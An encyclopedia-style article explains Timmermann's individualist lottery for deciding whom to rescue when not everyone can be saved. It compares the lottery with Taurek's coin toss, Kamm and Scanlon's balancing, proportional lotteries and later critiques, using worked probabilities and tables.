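# Timmermann's individualist lottery: choosing whom to save when not everyone can be saved

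## The numbers problem and the answers Timmermann faced

The individualist lottery is a procedure for deciding whom to rescue when a rescuer cannot save everyone. The philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed it in a 2004 article in *Analysis*. The rescuer picks one of the endangered people at random, with equal chances for each, and saves that person first, then everyone else in that person's group. People in larger groups are therefore more likely to survive, although the rescuer never adds one person's claim to another's. A claim is what an endangered person can demand of the rescuer on his or her own behalf. The proposal is part of the debate about the numbers problem, the question of whether a rescuer should save the larger of two groups, and why.

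The numbers problem can arise with just three people. A is on one island, and B and C are on another. All three will drown unless a boat reaches them, and the only boat can reach just one island in time. The rescuer knows none of them and has no special obligation to any of them, and each has as much to lose as the others. A situation like this, in which only the numbers distinguish the people in danger, is a rescue conflict.

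Most people answer at once that the boat should go to B and C. They reason that two deaths are worse than one, and that a rescuer who can prevent either outcome should prevent the worse one. The rule that the rescuer must go straight to the larger group is called saving the greater number. The usual argument for it relies on aggregation, which combines the losses of B and C into one total and weighs that total against A's loss. Utilitarians accept this. Many other philosophers want to reach the same verdict without aggregation because they worry that adding up the claims of separate individuals could lead to a tyranny of the majority, as Lee (2016) explains in *Against Hirose’s Argument for Saving the Greater Number*.

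### Taurek's argument

The modern debate starts with *Should the Numbers Count?*, in which Taurek (1977) rejects the verdict itself. He borrowed a case from Philippa Foot in which six people need a drug. One, whom Taurek names David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that the drug's owner has a duty to give it to the five. His central argument, applied to the islands, runs as follows.

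1. A death matters to the rescuer as a loss to the person who dies. For B it is worse if B dies, for C it is worse if C dies, and for A it is worse if A dies.
2. No one suffers two deaths. B loses no more because C drowns as well, and neither of them loses anything greater than A would lose. Whoever says that the deaths of B and C are together worse has to say for whom they are worse, and there is no such person.
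3. A rescuer with equal concern for all three will therefore compare their losses one person at a time. Each comparison comes out even, so the rescuer has no reason to prefer either island.
4. The rescuer can express that equal concern by giving each person an equal chance of survival. A coin toss between the islands gives A, B and C a chance of one half each.

Taurek would toss a coin even with fifty people on one side and one on the other. He thinks the reason for saving more objects doesn't carry over to people. Someone who can carry either five equally valuable objects or one out of a fire will naturally take the five, because their value to the owner adds up, whereas what happens to people matters because it matters to them. On his view, pain doesn't add up across people either. Many people's minor headaches do not amount to anyone's having a migraine, and it would be contemptible for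 a crowd to ask one person to bear a great pain so that each of them could avoid a smaller one.

Taurek also argues from permission. If the drug belonged to David, he could surely keep it and live. Taurek infers that a third party with no special obligations may take David's side too, so no one has a duty to save the five. This argument is weaker than the one from separate losses, which does not depend on it. People commonly allow someone a latitude in defending his own life that they do not extend to a bystander, and Taurek has to accept that a bystander may spare one person the loss of an arm and let another die.

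That argument depends on its second step. Annette Dufner and Bettina Schöne-Seifert replied in 2019 that some values belong to no one in particular and can, under certain conditions, be added across people. Spiegel (2025), in *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity*, answers that they don't explain how a value for a group arises from values for its members, which is what Taurek had said he did not understand about his opponents' view.

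Lang and Lawlor (2016) argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* that, from B's position alone, a one-half chance of rescue is worse than certain rescue. B has to accept it only because A gets the same chance, and no single person's point of view includes that comparison. If Taurek may step outside individual points of view to find value in equal chances, they argue, others may do so to find value in saving more people. They conclude that both values are real and that sometimes one prevails and sometimes the other. Taurek has some room to reply, since comparing B's chance with A's is not the same as adding B's loss to C's, but he can no longer rely only on the observation that no one dies twice.

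Commentators also disagree about what Taurek wants the rescuer to do. Lee reads him as arguing that one should flip the coin. Lang and Lawlor read the article as permitting the toss without requiring it. Doggett (2009) reads it the same way in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, as does Walden (2014), more tentatively, in a footnote to *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*. The text favours this weaker reading. Taurek reports what he would do ("Perhaps I could flip a coin"), and he defends giving the whole drug to a friend, which a general duty to toss would rule out. He firmly asserts that, special obligations apart, the larger group has no right to be preferred for its size. He allows that a coast guard captain may have to sail to the larger group, but he traces that duty to a policy that everyone with a share in the ship could have accepted beforehand.

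### Two ways to favour B and C without adding

Frances Kamm, in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), share Taurek's distrust of adding up losses across people, but still think the boat should go to B and C. Kamm considered an argument that substitutes one person for another. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, sets out its steps: it is just as bad if A alone dies as if B alone dies; it is worse if B and C both die than if B alone dies; so it is worse if B and C both die than if A alone dies.

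Iwao Hirose gave the argument a formal shape in 2001, with three outcomes:

- X: A lives, B and C die.
- Y: B lives, A and C die.
- Z: B and C live, A dies.

The principle of impartiality holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in the identities of the people, so X and Y are equally good. The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, so Z is better than Y, since C gains and no one loses. It follows, without adding C's claim to B's, that Z is better than X. To derive a duty from this ranking, Hirose needs the further premise that it is at least prima facie right to bring about the best outcome. Lee notes that Hirose openly takes this premise from consequentialism.

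Brooks objects that Y is not an available option, since a boat that reaches B can also take C. This does little to weaken an argument about which outcomes are better, because one can rank outcomes that one cannot bring about. Lee complains that Hirose switches between two principles without a rule for when to use each, since the Pareto principle, applied first, cannot rank X against Y. Yet a principle that does not rank a pair does not contradict one that does. Lee's other objection is more serious. The Pareto principle is attractive because a change that makes someone worse off never counts as an improvement under it. Once Impartiality lets B stand in for A, this safeguard is lost, and A dies for the sake of an improvement that the Pareto principle supported only for C. Kamm had a related doubt, which Brooks reports, that one can arrive at the ranking while equally attached to everyone,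 but in acting on it one favours the people one saves over the person one abandons. Anyone who agrees with Taurek will challenge the argument's first step by asking for whom X and Y are equally good.

Kamm's and Scanlon's main argument, which does not rely on a ranking of outcomes, begins with an objection to tossing a coin. Suppose that only A and B are in danger, one on each island. The rescuer may toss a coin. If C then joins B and the rescuer still tosses a coin, C can object that his presence has made no difference. Kamm writes, in a passage that Walden quotes, that tossing a coin between one person and any number of others means behaving "no differently than if it was a contest between one and one". C's life ought to have the same significance as anyone else's, so his presence ought to affect the decision.

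Kamm and Scanlon use balancing to explain how C's presence should make a difference. If A were alone, the rescuer would have to save A. B's equally strong claim on the other side cancels that requirement and leaves the rescuer free to save either. No claim is left to balance C's, and Scanlon holds that C's claim must at least be able to break the tie. The boat therefore goes to B and C, and neither Kamm nor Scanlon thinks that this involves adding claims together.

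Michael Otsuka replied in 2000 that it does. C's claim alone would only tie with A's. It breaks the tie because B's claim is already there, so the two claims defeat A's together, and Brooks accepts this diagnosis for this case. *Who is afraid of numbers* presents Kamm's later account of who is entitled to complain, which gives a possible answer: only a person whose claim no one else's balances can complaint against a rescuer who ignores the numbers, and B merely benefits from C's success. This describes the result but doesn't remove the difficulty, because C is unopposed only after B has been matched with A, and one could equally match C with A and leave B unmatched.

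Against the complaint about the coin, Doggett points out that C does make a difference when the rescuer is free to choose either island. The rescuer may now save C, and must take C along if the boat goes to B. Under saving the greater number, a fourth person, D, who joins B and C makes only this same difference, since the boat was going there anyway. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, gives a case that is harder for that rule to handle. One person is on one island and three are on the other, and then a second person joins the one. The rule still sends the boat to the three, so the newcomer changes nothing and drowns.

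The marginal difference criterion requires each additional person to make a difference to how the rescuer decides. Taken strictly, it counts against both flipping a coin and saving the greater number.

### Proportional chances and the claims of fairness

Kamm also discussed the procedure of proportional chances, which meets the criterion. In this procedure, the most common form of weighted lottery, each group's chance of rescue equals its share of all the people in danger. In effect, A, B and C each hold a third of the total chance. Since one trip saves both B and C, they pool their thirds, so their island has a two-thirds chance and A's island has a one-third chance. The table shows how the two islands' chances change as people arrive.

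| People in danger | Coin toss | Saving the greater number | Proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1/2 and 1/2 | no larger group | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| A against B and C | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| A against B, C and D | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| A and E against B, C and D | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 2/5 and 3/5 |

The last column is the only one in which every arrival changes the odds, and the change always favours the newcomer's own island. According to Doggett, Kamm and Scanlon accept that a weighted lottery is fair in that similar people make similar differences, but they reject it because people make the wrong kind of difference. That C is about to drown is a reason to save C, and the lottery turns it into a reason to adjust the odds. Scanlon argues that once the rescuer has given full weight to the reason for saving each person, going straight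 to B and C is not unfair to A, and the rescuer has no need to "reshuffle the moral deck".

This reply convinces only those who already accept that an unopposed claim decides the matter, which balancing was meant to establish. Walden notes that several writers reached the opposite conclusion to Kamm and Scanlon. If the coin toss is wrong because it ignores C, a lottery in which C has a ticket fixes this just as well as saving the greater number does, and it still gives A a chance.

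John Broome distinguished what is fair from what the rescuer ought to do, two questions that the others tend to treat as one. As Piller explains the theory in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness requires that equal claims receive equal treatment. Because fairness is purely comparative, the only perfectly fair course would be to leave all three to drown, which a rescuer plainly should not do. A lottery with equal chances is second best. It satisfies only some of the claims, but it gives everyone the same chance of being saved. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome examined three procedures that Kamm considers fair, rejected her arguments for all of them, and concluded that the coin toss is the only fair one. Even so, a rescuer who can save five people or one should save the five without tossing a coin, because the good of saving more lives outweighs the unfairness.

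Broome's position can explain both why tossing a coin is attractive and why we are convinced that the boat should go to B and C, but the second explanation relies on aggregation. On his view, claims call for both equal treatment and satisfaction, and Piller writes that, for satisfaction, the more claims one satisfies the better. This counts the total of satisfied claims, which Taurek refused to recognise.

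Each of these answers has a drawback for someone who refuses to add people's claims together but thinks that C's arrival must count. Tossing a coin involves no adding, but C's arrival makes no difference to the procedure. Balancing takes C into account, but C's claim may win only with the help of B's, and A is left with no chance of being saved. The proportional lottery takes everyone into account, but it gives groups chances according to their size, so it again relies on the number of people on each island. Timmermann looked for a procedure that would count each of the three as a separate person without adding their claims.

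## How the individualist lottery works and what Timmermann claims for it

Timmermann (2004), in *The Individualist Lottery*, replaces Taurek's coin with a wheel of fortune. Barnett (2021), in *Save the Five*, quotes Timmermann's description of the four-step procedure.

1. The rescuer divides a wheel into equal sectors, one for each person in danger, and writes a name on each. A, B and C get a third of the wheel each.
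2. The rescuer spins the wheel once.
3. The rescuer must save the person whose sector comes up, and sails to that person's island.
4. On arrival, the rescuer has a new duty to save anyone else who is there.

If A's sector comes up, A lives, and B and C drown. If B's or C's sector comes up, the rescuer sails to that person and, once there, has to take the other too.

The wheel always picks a person rather than an island. When the rescuer sets out for B, the only reason is that B has won. C's presence creates a duty only after the boat has landed. By then A has lost the draw, so C's claim no longer competes with anyone's.

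### The odds

If n people are in danger, each has a 1/n chance of winning. But a person also survives if someone else on the same island wins. Suppose no one belongs to more than one group. A group of k people then holds k of the n sectors, and since only one sector can come up, the group's chance of rescue is k/n. For each member, 1/n of this comes from winning and (k − 1)/n from a companion's winning. B has a one-third chance of winning and another one-third chance of being saved because C wins. A has no companion, so A survives only by winning. Timmermann acknowledges that some people "stand a good chance of benefiting from someone else's good luck".

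In Taurek's drug case, the wheel has six sectors. David, who needs the whole supply, survives only if his sector comes up, so his chance is 1/6. If one of the other five wins, the rescuer must, after treating the winner, share the rest of the drug among the remaining four, so each of the five has a 5/6 chance of survival.

The table compares the individualist lottery with the coin toss and with saving the greater number. The expected number of survivors is the sum of each group's size multiplied by its chance of rescue. For the individualist lottery in the drug case, this gives (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 5) = 26/6.

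| Case | Procedure | Chance of the one | Chance of the larger group | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 1 against 2 | Individualist lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 (about 1.67) |
| 1 against 2 | Saving the greater number | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 against 5 | Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 1 against 5 | Individualist lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 26/6 (about 4.33) |
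| 1 against 5 | Saving the greater number | 0 | 1 | 5 |

*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) suggests scoring a lottery by dividing the expected number of survivors by the largest number the rescuer could save. The individualist lottery scores 83 per cent in the island case and 87 per cent in the drug case. With two separate groups, the smaller r times the size of the larger, its score is (1 + r²)/(1 + r). This is lowest, at just under 83 per cent, when r is about 0.41.

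With many groups, the expected number of survivors can be far lower. Tank and colleagues imagine 1,500 people, with 500 in one group and the other 1,000 in separate pairs. The group of 500 holds a third of the tickets, so the rescuer will probably save just two people, and the expected number of survivors is 168. Timmermann writes that his lottery makes the rescue of the larger group "more, much more, vastly more" likely, according to its size. That is true when there are two groups of unequal size, but here the odds are two to one against the group of 500. Those 500 people still do much better than under Taurek's principle, which would give each of the 501 groups an equal chance. Tank and colleagues conclude that any lottery in which each person has the same influence on the result must sometimes favour small groups in this way.

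### Timmermann's case against the other procedures

Timmermann objects that a coin offers two chances for three claims. To give the claims of A, B and C equal weight, he writes, "a coin will not do", because B and C would have to share a side. Walden calls Taurek's procedure an island lottery and Timmermann's a people lottery. Taurek gives everyone a one-half chance of survival, whereas Timmermann gives everyone a one-third chance of winning and accepts that B and C are then twice as likely to survive as A. His objection is persuasive only if each claim needs its own ticket, because someone who thinks that equal claims entitle people to equal chances of survival will not mind that B and C share a side of the coin.

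Timmermann has two objections to balancing. In a passage that Spiegel quotes, he says that one person's claim can never simply be "struck off" by another's, and that equal claims "call for arbitration, not for arbitrariness". The choice of tie-breaker is arbitrary because nothing about B or C settles which of them the rescuer should match with A. A defender of balancing can reply that this choice is harmless, since the boat goes to the same island either way. The objection about striking off claims is harder to answer. A's claim is as strong as B's or C's, yet once the rescuer has matched it with one of theirs, it has no further effect and A has no chance of rescue. Like Otsuka, Timmermann also thinks that Scanlon's account "relies on aggregation" after all.

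Timmermann rejects saving the greater number out of the same concern for A. In his lottery, he writes, "no one's claim is ever balanced off or discounted". Whoever loses has had bad luck but cannot complain that the rescuer treated them unfairly. He calls the common feeling that one ought to save the larger group "just an overgeneralization" (quoted in Bradley 2009, *Saving People and Flipping Coins*).

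Timmermann's disagreement with the proportional lottery is subtler, because he accepts its odds. A proportional lottery for the three islanders uses a wheel with two sectors, one for each island. The rescuer assigns chances to groups, making one sector twice as big as the other because it stands for twice as many people. Erasing the line between B's sector and C's on Timmermann's wheel would make the two wheels look the same. But his rescuer gives B and C a one-third chance each, and their island's two-thirds chance is a by-product.

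### Does the rescuer have to count?

Timmermann claims, correctly, that the rescuer need not count the people on each island. Drawing names from a hat illustrates this better than his wheel, which no one can divide into equal sectors without knowing how many are needed. The rescuer can write each name on a slip as reports come in, put the slips in a hat and draw one, without knowing how many slips there are or how many people are on each island. The rescuer only has to make sure that no name is missing and then find out where the winner is. The number of people on an island therefore need never be among the rescuer's reasons for going there.

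The odds still depend on the size of each group, because two of the three slips lead to the island where B and C are, whether or not the rescuer has noticed. Spiegel's main objection starts from this fact. She accepts that the lottery doesn't add up people's welfare and that no one has the special role of tie-breaker. But she argues that a "natural aggregation" of individuals, the mere fact that some of them are in the same place, still plays a large part in deciding who lives. She also thinks we expect a fair procedure to make up for the bad luck of belonging to the smaller group.

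Timmermann can accept the first part of this. The subtitle of his article is "how people count, but not their numbers", and he never denies that people in larger groups have better odds. He denies only that the size of a group gives the rescuer a reason to favour it. The demand for compensation is a real challenge, but meeting it would mean returning to Taurek's coin, which prevents group size from affecting anyone's chance. Spiegel does not seem to want to return to the coin, because she also finds the wheel less plausible as the larger group grows, and certainly when it is one against a hundred. That worry points towards saving the greater number. No single change in the odds could satisfy both complaints, since one would raise the lone person's chance and the other would lower it.

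### Practical equivalence and the people on the rocks

Timmermann describes his lottery as "practically, but not philosophically, equivalent" to the proportional lottery. When groups are separate, each person's share of the total chance can go to only one group, so a group of k people out of n has a k/n chance in both lotteries. They differ philosophically because a group's size justifies its chance in the proportional lottery, whereas in Timmermann's each person has an equal ticket, and the winner's companions are saved because of a duty that arises after the draw.

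Adams argues that the two lotteries are not always equivalent even in practice. They can have different implications when the rescuer discovers more people after holding a lottery. Suppose a rescuer tosses a coin between two people and then notices that each has a companion. The proportional lottery would also give each pair a one-half chance, so its supporters can let the result stand. But the companions had no chance of winning the toss, so a supporter of the individualist lottery has to start again with four names.

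Adams's main example is longer. A man called John is trying to rescue people stranded on two rocks, and he follows the proportional lottery.

1. John sees one person on the first rock and two on the second. He holds a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3. The first rock wins, and he swims towards it.
2. He notices a third person on the second rock. The chances should now be 1/4 and 3/4, so he holds a new lottery. This time the second rock wins, and he changes direction.
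3. He notices another person on each rock, which makes two against four. He still has time to reach either rock or to hold another lottery.

Two against four is the same proportion as one against two, so John's first lottery gave both rocks the right chances, although he had seen only half of the people. Adams thinks that the proportional lottery, on its most plausible interpretation, requires John to respect that result, because what matters on this view is that each group gets its proportional chance. John must then turn round again and save the two people on the first rock.

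If John had been drawing names instead, he could not go back to the first result, because three of the six people had no ticket in the first draw and two had none in the second. He would have to draw again with all six names. A rescuer must therefore rerun the individualist lottery whenever someone new turns up, but need not rerun the proportional lottery if an earlier one happened to have the right odds.

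Adams also thinks it would be wrong to make John turn back without a new draw. Just before the last discovery, John was required to save the people on the second rock. One more person then appeared on each side, with equally strong claims. Adams argues that this could at most justify a new lottery. The individualist lottery is consistent with this because it requires only another draw.

A supporter of the proportional lottery could avoid the problem by saying that a lottery is binding only if the rescuer took everyone into account when setting the odds. John's first lottery had the right odds by accident, so he would have to hold another, and the proportional and individualist lotteries would again be equivalent in practice. Adams answers that if it matters exactly how many people there are, and not only what proportion are in each group, it is unclear why a lottery between groups should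 ever be enough. This seems too quick, because a rule can require the rescuer to take everyone into account without requiring a separate ticket for each person. But Adams's example does show that supporters of the proportional lottery need to add this rule, which the individualist lottery already contains.

### Making a difference, and the case for the coin

Since its odds match those of the proportional lottery when groups are separate, the individualist lottery also responds to every new arrival, and a short proof shows why. If one person joins a group of k among n people, the group's chance rises from k/n to (k + 1)/(n + 1). The increase is

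(k + 1)/(n + 1) − k/n = (n − k)/(n(n + 1)),

which is greater than zero as long as someone is outside the group. It makes no difference to the proof whether the group is the larger or the smaller one. The lottery therefore meets the marginal difference criterion in every case with separate groups. Several arrivals can still cancel one another out, as they do between one against two and two against four, but each of them changes the odds when he or she arrives.

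When D joins B and C, A's chance of being saved falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the group's chance rises by the same amount. If the rule were to save the greater number, D's arrival would not have harmed A, because A would have had no chance to begin with.

How much meeting the criterion counts in the lottery's favour depends on why newcomers should make a difference at all. Kamm thought that equal concern requires it. Muñoz (2024), who takes no side on Timmermann's lottery, argues in *Each Counts for One* that it does not. He borrows two ideas from voting theory. A rule is anonymous if swapping people around, with everything else the same, never changes the result. It is responsive if one person who changes sides can always break a tie. Majority rule is both. A unanimity rule is anonymous but not responsive, yet it treats all voters as equals because each has the same veto. Muñoz concludes that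 equality requires only anonymity. The coin toss is also anonymous, so if he is right, a supporter of the wheel can't accuse it of treating people unequally merely because C's arrival leaves the odds unchanged.

Huseby (2011), in *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?*, argues that non-consequentialists, who deny that only outcomes matter morally, should prefer tossing a coin to spinning the wheel of the individualist lottery. Unlike Taurek, he believes that they have reason to save the larger group directly in most situations, and his conclusion covers only cases in which they must use one of the two devices. He grants that the lottery arguably meets the marginal difference criterion better than any other solution, but he doubts the criterion and thinks that the lottery fails even if the criterion is sound. Part of the wheel's appeal is that it usually saves the larger group. Huseby thinks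 that a non-consequentialist defence of the wheel cannot rely on this, and the coin seems to him no less fair.

This is a serious problem for Timmermann because he cannot defend his lottery by arguing that it saves more lives on average. That argument would rely on the total number of lives saved, which he set out to avoid. He can instead defend it by saying that it gives each person a separate and equal chance of winning.

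Huseby points out that this reason is awkward when the groups are the same size. Suppose that A and E are on one island and B and C are on the other. A coin and a wheel with four sectors both give each pair a chance of one half. But if a coin is unsuitable for three people because it has only two sides, it is also unsuitable for four. Timmermann's reasoning seems to imply that tossing a coin between two pairs is in some sense wrong, which Huseby finds "overly formalistic".

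Timmermann could allow the coin here on the ground that it gives the right odds. But a proportional lottery also gives the right odds between A and the pair B and C, so he would lose his reason for insisting on a ticket for each person in that case. Or he could forbid the coin and tell the rescuer to put four names in a hat. This would take the rescuer almost no effort, but Timmermann would have to explain why B is entitled to a separate ticket that changes no one's chance of survival.

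## The step from the person drawn to the group rescued

A, B and C have equal tickets on Timmermann's wheel, yet B and C are each twice as likely to survive as A, because the rescuer saves both of them if either wins. People on the same island thus benefit from one another's tickets, which is called pooling. Without pooling, equal tickets would give everyone an equal chance of survival, so pooling needs a justification.

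### Drawing winners or drawing losers

Iwao Hirose argued in 2007 that a lottery of this kind faces a problem whether or not it allows pooling. If it forbids pooling, B and C must each have a one-third chance, like A. The rescuer could take only the winner into the boat and leave the winner's companion on the beach. Or the rescuer could give B and C a single one-third chance of being rescued together, and save nobody in the remaining third of cases. Either way, someone drowns whom the rescuer could have saved without making anyone worse off. To avoid this while keeping the three chances equal, the rescuer has to raise each to one half, the highest equal chance possible, which is what Taurek's coin toss gives.

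If the lottery allows pooling, Hirose has a different objection. A rescuer who cannot save everyone could equally draw the name of someone to abandon. If B's or C's name comes up, the boat stays away from their island, so both drown and A lives. A now has a 2/3 chance of survival, and B and C have 1/3. Hirose calls this an inverse lottery. In Taurek's drug case it would give David a 5/6 chance and the other five a 1/6 chance. Newcomers would also harm their own companions, since D's arrival would cut B's and C's chances from 1/3 to 1/4. Hirose does not recommend this procedure, but uses it to argue that equal tickets alone cannot explain why the larger group should have the better odds, since A, B and C have equal tickets here just as they do on Timmermann's wheel.

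Walden, who argues that people's positions on the islands already amount to a lottery, makes a similar point about lotteries in general. Anyone can reverse a lottery by treating its winners as losers, and he sees no way to choose between a lottery and its reversal without considering the numbers. In a footnote he uses this against Timmermann, whose reasoning he thinks would equally support picking a person to abandon. Timmermann cannot reply that his version saves more people, since he refuses to rely on totals.

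He has another answer, based on what a claim is. Each islander can demand to be rescued, but nobody can demand that B be abandoned. If B wins, the rescuer owes B a rescue and must sail to B. If B loses, that only means the boat will not sail for B's sake. A and C still have claims, and the rescuer still has to decide between them. The inverse lottery skips this decision and treats C as a loser too, although C's name has not been drawn.

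### Eliminating people one at a time

Ben Saunders used this gap in a 2009 reply to Hirose. He noted that the two objections conflict, since the inverse lottery relies on the pooling that the first objection rules out. He then showed what happens if the rescuer draws losers without assuming that B and C must lose together.

1. The rescuer draws one name, and that person has lost.
2. If it is A's name, only B and C are left. The boat can take both, so there is no conflict and no need for another draw.
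3. If it is B's or C's name, the rescuer draws again between A and the other one.
4. If A survives the second draw, the boat goes to A. Otherwise it goes to the other island, and the rescuer saves both people there, including the one who lost the first draw.

The table follows each branch of this decision tree, with and without the final act of saving a companion.

| First to lose | Second to lose | Chance | Survivors if the rescuer leaves earlier losers behind | Survivors if the rescuer takes the companion |
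|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no second draw | 1/3 | B and C | B and C |
| B | A | 1/6 | C | B and C |
| B | C | 1/6 | A | A |
| C | A | 1/6 | B | B and C |
| C | B | 1/6 | A | A |

A's chance is one third in both columns. If the rescuer leaves earlier losers behind, B and C each have a one-half chance, and there is a one-third chance that the rescuer will leave someone on the beach for no reason. Saunders thinks it would be fetishistic to leave someone behind just because they lost an earlier draw, made when the rescuer could not yet save them as well. If the rescuer takes the companion too, B and C each have a two-thirds chance, the same as on Timmermann's wheel.

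When the groups don't overlap, Saunders's procedure provably gives each group the same chance of rescue as Timmermann's, though Saunders didn't claim that the results would always match. Suppose the rescuer lists everyone's name in a random order, eliminates people from the top until everyone left belongs to the same group, and saves that whole group. The last person on the list must belong to it, because the rescuer always stops before eliminating that person. Each of the n people is equally likely to come last, so a group of k people has a k/n chance of rescue, however many other groups there are. Timmermann's procedure saves the group of the first person on the list, which gives the same odds because each person is also equally likely to come first.

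So drawing losers favours the smaller group only if one person's loss also eliminates that person's companions. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* treats Saunders's reversal mainly as a way of answering Hirose. It treats discussing the lottery in its original form as harmless, and the proof supports this.

The reply still needs a reason for letting companions share good luck but not bad luck. Saunders suggests that the better outcome may justify a little unfairness, or that fairness itself may require the rescuer to satisfy as many claims as possible once they no longer conflict. Timmermann can give a simpler reason, which is that the companion still has a claim to rescue and nobody else now needs the place in the boat.

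All three rely on the idea that the rescuer should help some people when this doesn't make the others worse off. Barnett defends a version of it, on which we should improve one person's chance of survival if no one else is affected. He expects even committed followers of Taurek to accept this, and uses it to argue for saving the greater number when the rescuer doesn't know who is in which group.

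But whether an improvement makes anyone worse off depends on the starting point. Once A has lost the draw, leaving B on the beach would not help A. Before the draw, though, the rescuer could still toss a coin, which would give A a one-half chance instead of one third. If everyone starts with a one-third chance, the coin raises each person's chance by one sixth, while Saunders's procedure raises B's and C's by one third and leaves A's unchanged. Neither result is better for everyone than the other. Saunders has shown that a rescuer can avoid waste without going back to the coin, but not that the coin is worse. To show that, Timmermann still has to rely on his view that each claim needs its own ticket.

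### When the winner belongs to several groups

The wheel picks a person, and in the cases so far that has determined which group the rescuer should save. It doesn't when three people, A, B and C, are on a rock and the boat has two free seats. Any two of them can go, so each person belongs to two possible pairs. If A wins, A gets a seat, but Timmermann's rule does not determine whether B or C should get the other. This is an overlap case, a rescue conflict in which at least one person belongs to more than one of the groups the rescuer could save.

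Vong (2020) argues in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* that overlap cases force anyone who favours lotteries to accept a weighted one, because an unweighted lottery is sometimes impossible or implausible. Hausman (2022) discusses one of Vong's examples in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, with six people and four possible couples: P with Q, P with R, S with T, and S with U. P's chance is always the sum of Q's and R's, so the six cannot all have the same chance unless that chance is zero. Vong suggests giving each couple a one-quarter chance, which gives P and S a one-half chance each and the other four a one-quarter chance each.

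Timmermann's lottery can handle such cases if the rescuer repeats the draw, an extension that Vong considers and Tank and colleagues find plausible. Once P has won, Q and R have competing claims to go with P, so the rescuer draws between them. In larger cases the rescuer keeps drawing from those who could still be saved with everyone already chosen, until it is clear which group to save. With the six people above, the couple P and Q can win in two ways. Q may come up first, with a chance of 1/6, or P may come up first and then Q, with a chance of 1/12. The couple's total chance is therefore 1/4, as Vong recommends.

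Vong's main objection to the repeated draw uses a case with 1,000 people. The rescuer can save numbers 1 to 500, or numbers 501 to 1,000, or any two people from the whole thousand. If number 300 wins the first draw, any of the other 999 could still be saved along with 300, so all of them take part in the second draw. If number 400 wins the second draw, the rescuer saves all of the first 500, since that group includes both winners. If number 600 wins it instead, the rescuer can save only 300 and 600, because they belong to different groups of 500.

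Of the 999 people in the second draw, 500 are from the other half. The chance that the rescuer saves only a pair is therefore 500/999, or 50.05 per cent, and each half has a 24.975 per cent chance of being saved. Tank and colleagues quote Vong as calling a theory that counts this as fair "deeply implausible".

Vong's own procedure, the exclusive composition-sensitive lottery, also starts by giving each of n people an equal share of 1/n. It then divides each person's share among the groups to which that person belongs, giving more to groups that contain more of the person's companions. Vong leaves out some companions whose fates are tied together in certain ways, but no one is left out in the case of the thousand. Number 300 has 499 companions in the first half and one in each of 999 pairs, or 1,498 in all. So 499/1,498 of number 300's share goes to the first half and 1/1,498 goes to each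 pair.

If the lottery picks two people from the same half, the rescuer saves that whole half, so the 499 pairs that number 300 forms with others in the first half also add to that half's chance of rescue. Only the 500 pairs with people from the other half lead the rescuer to save just two people. The chance of this is 500/1,498, or about a third, compared with just over a half for the repeated draw. The chances differ because Vong's lottery counts each of number 300's 499 companions twice, once as a member of the same half and once as a partner in a pair, while the repeated draw counts each of them once.

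### Must a fair lottery favour the largest groups?

Tank and colleagues reply that Vong's lottery has the same problem in an almost identical case. If the small groups are triples instead of pairs, so that the rescuer can save either half or any three people, Vong's lottery gives only about a 25 per cent chance of saving 500 people. Even with pairs, adding a third separate group of 500, for 1,500 people in all, gives the three large groups a combined chance of 49.9 per cent under Vong's lottery. If a chance below one half is reason enough to reject the repeated draw, it should be reason enough to reject Vong's lottery too.

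Every lottery in which equally strong claims have equal influence raises the same difficulty, even without overlap, as the case of 500 separate pairs against one group of 500 shows. Anyone who concludes from this difficulty that both lotteries are bad has the same reason to reject all such lotteries. Requiring that the largest groups always have the better combined chance would mean giving up equal influence, which was the main reason for holding a lottery.

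A weaker requirement is that each larger group should have a better chance than each smaller one. The repeated draw meets it in the case of the thousand, where each half has a chance of almost 25 per cent and each pair that could win has a chance of about 0.0002 per cent. Vong endorses a version of this requirement, but Tank and colleagues show that it too can conflict with equal influence. Suppose a rescuer can save either any three of the first four people in a group of six, or the last two together. The last two belong only to their own pair, so the pair gets both their shares, or 2/6. The four possible triples differ only in the names of their members, so the remaining 4/6 must be divided equally among them. Each triple gets 1/6, half as much as the smaller group.

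Tank and colleagues therefore abandon a pass mark and compare lotteries by their scores for expected survivors. The table gives these scores for the two versions of the case with 1,000 people.

| Small groups | Procedure | Chance of saving 500 people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair | Repeated draw | about 50% | 0.50 |
| Any pair | Vong's lottery | about 67% | 0.67 |
| Any triple | Repeated draw | about 25% | 0.2538 |
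| Any triple | Vong's lottery | about 25% | 0.2541 |

Vong's lottery does better in both versions, and Tank and colleagues could not construct a case in which the repeated draw does better. But the difference almost disappears when the pairs become triples, so it is hard to see how one procedure could be deeply implausible and the other fair. The score also measures something that Timmermann does not think the rescuer should try to increase. Tank and colleagues acknowledge that a reader may prefer to call it a test of how far a lottery saves the greater number, not a test of fairness.

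### Groups that make no difference

Hausman criticises Vong's lottery for a different reason. He imagines a rescuer who can save either Ann, Bill and Chuck, or Chuck and Diane. The rescuer could also save just Ann and Bill, or just Bill and Chuck, but would have no reason to, since all three can be saved together. Vong's lottery never selects either of these smaller pairs for rescue. Yet Diane's chance is 5/16 if the calculation includes them and 1/3 if they are removed first. Hausman finds it implausible that Diane's fair chance should depend on groups that have no chance of being chosen. The possible groups matter only because they determine whom the rescuer can save together, and these two add nothing to that.

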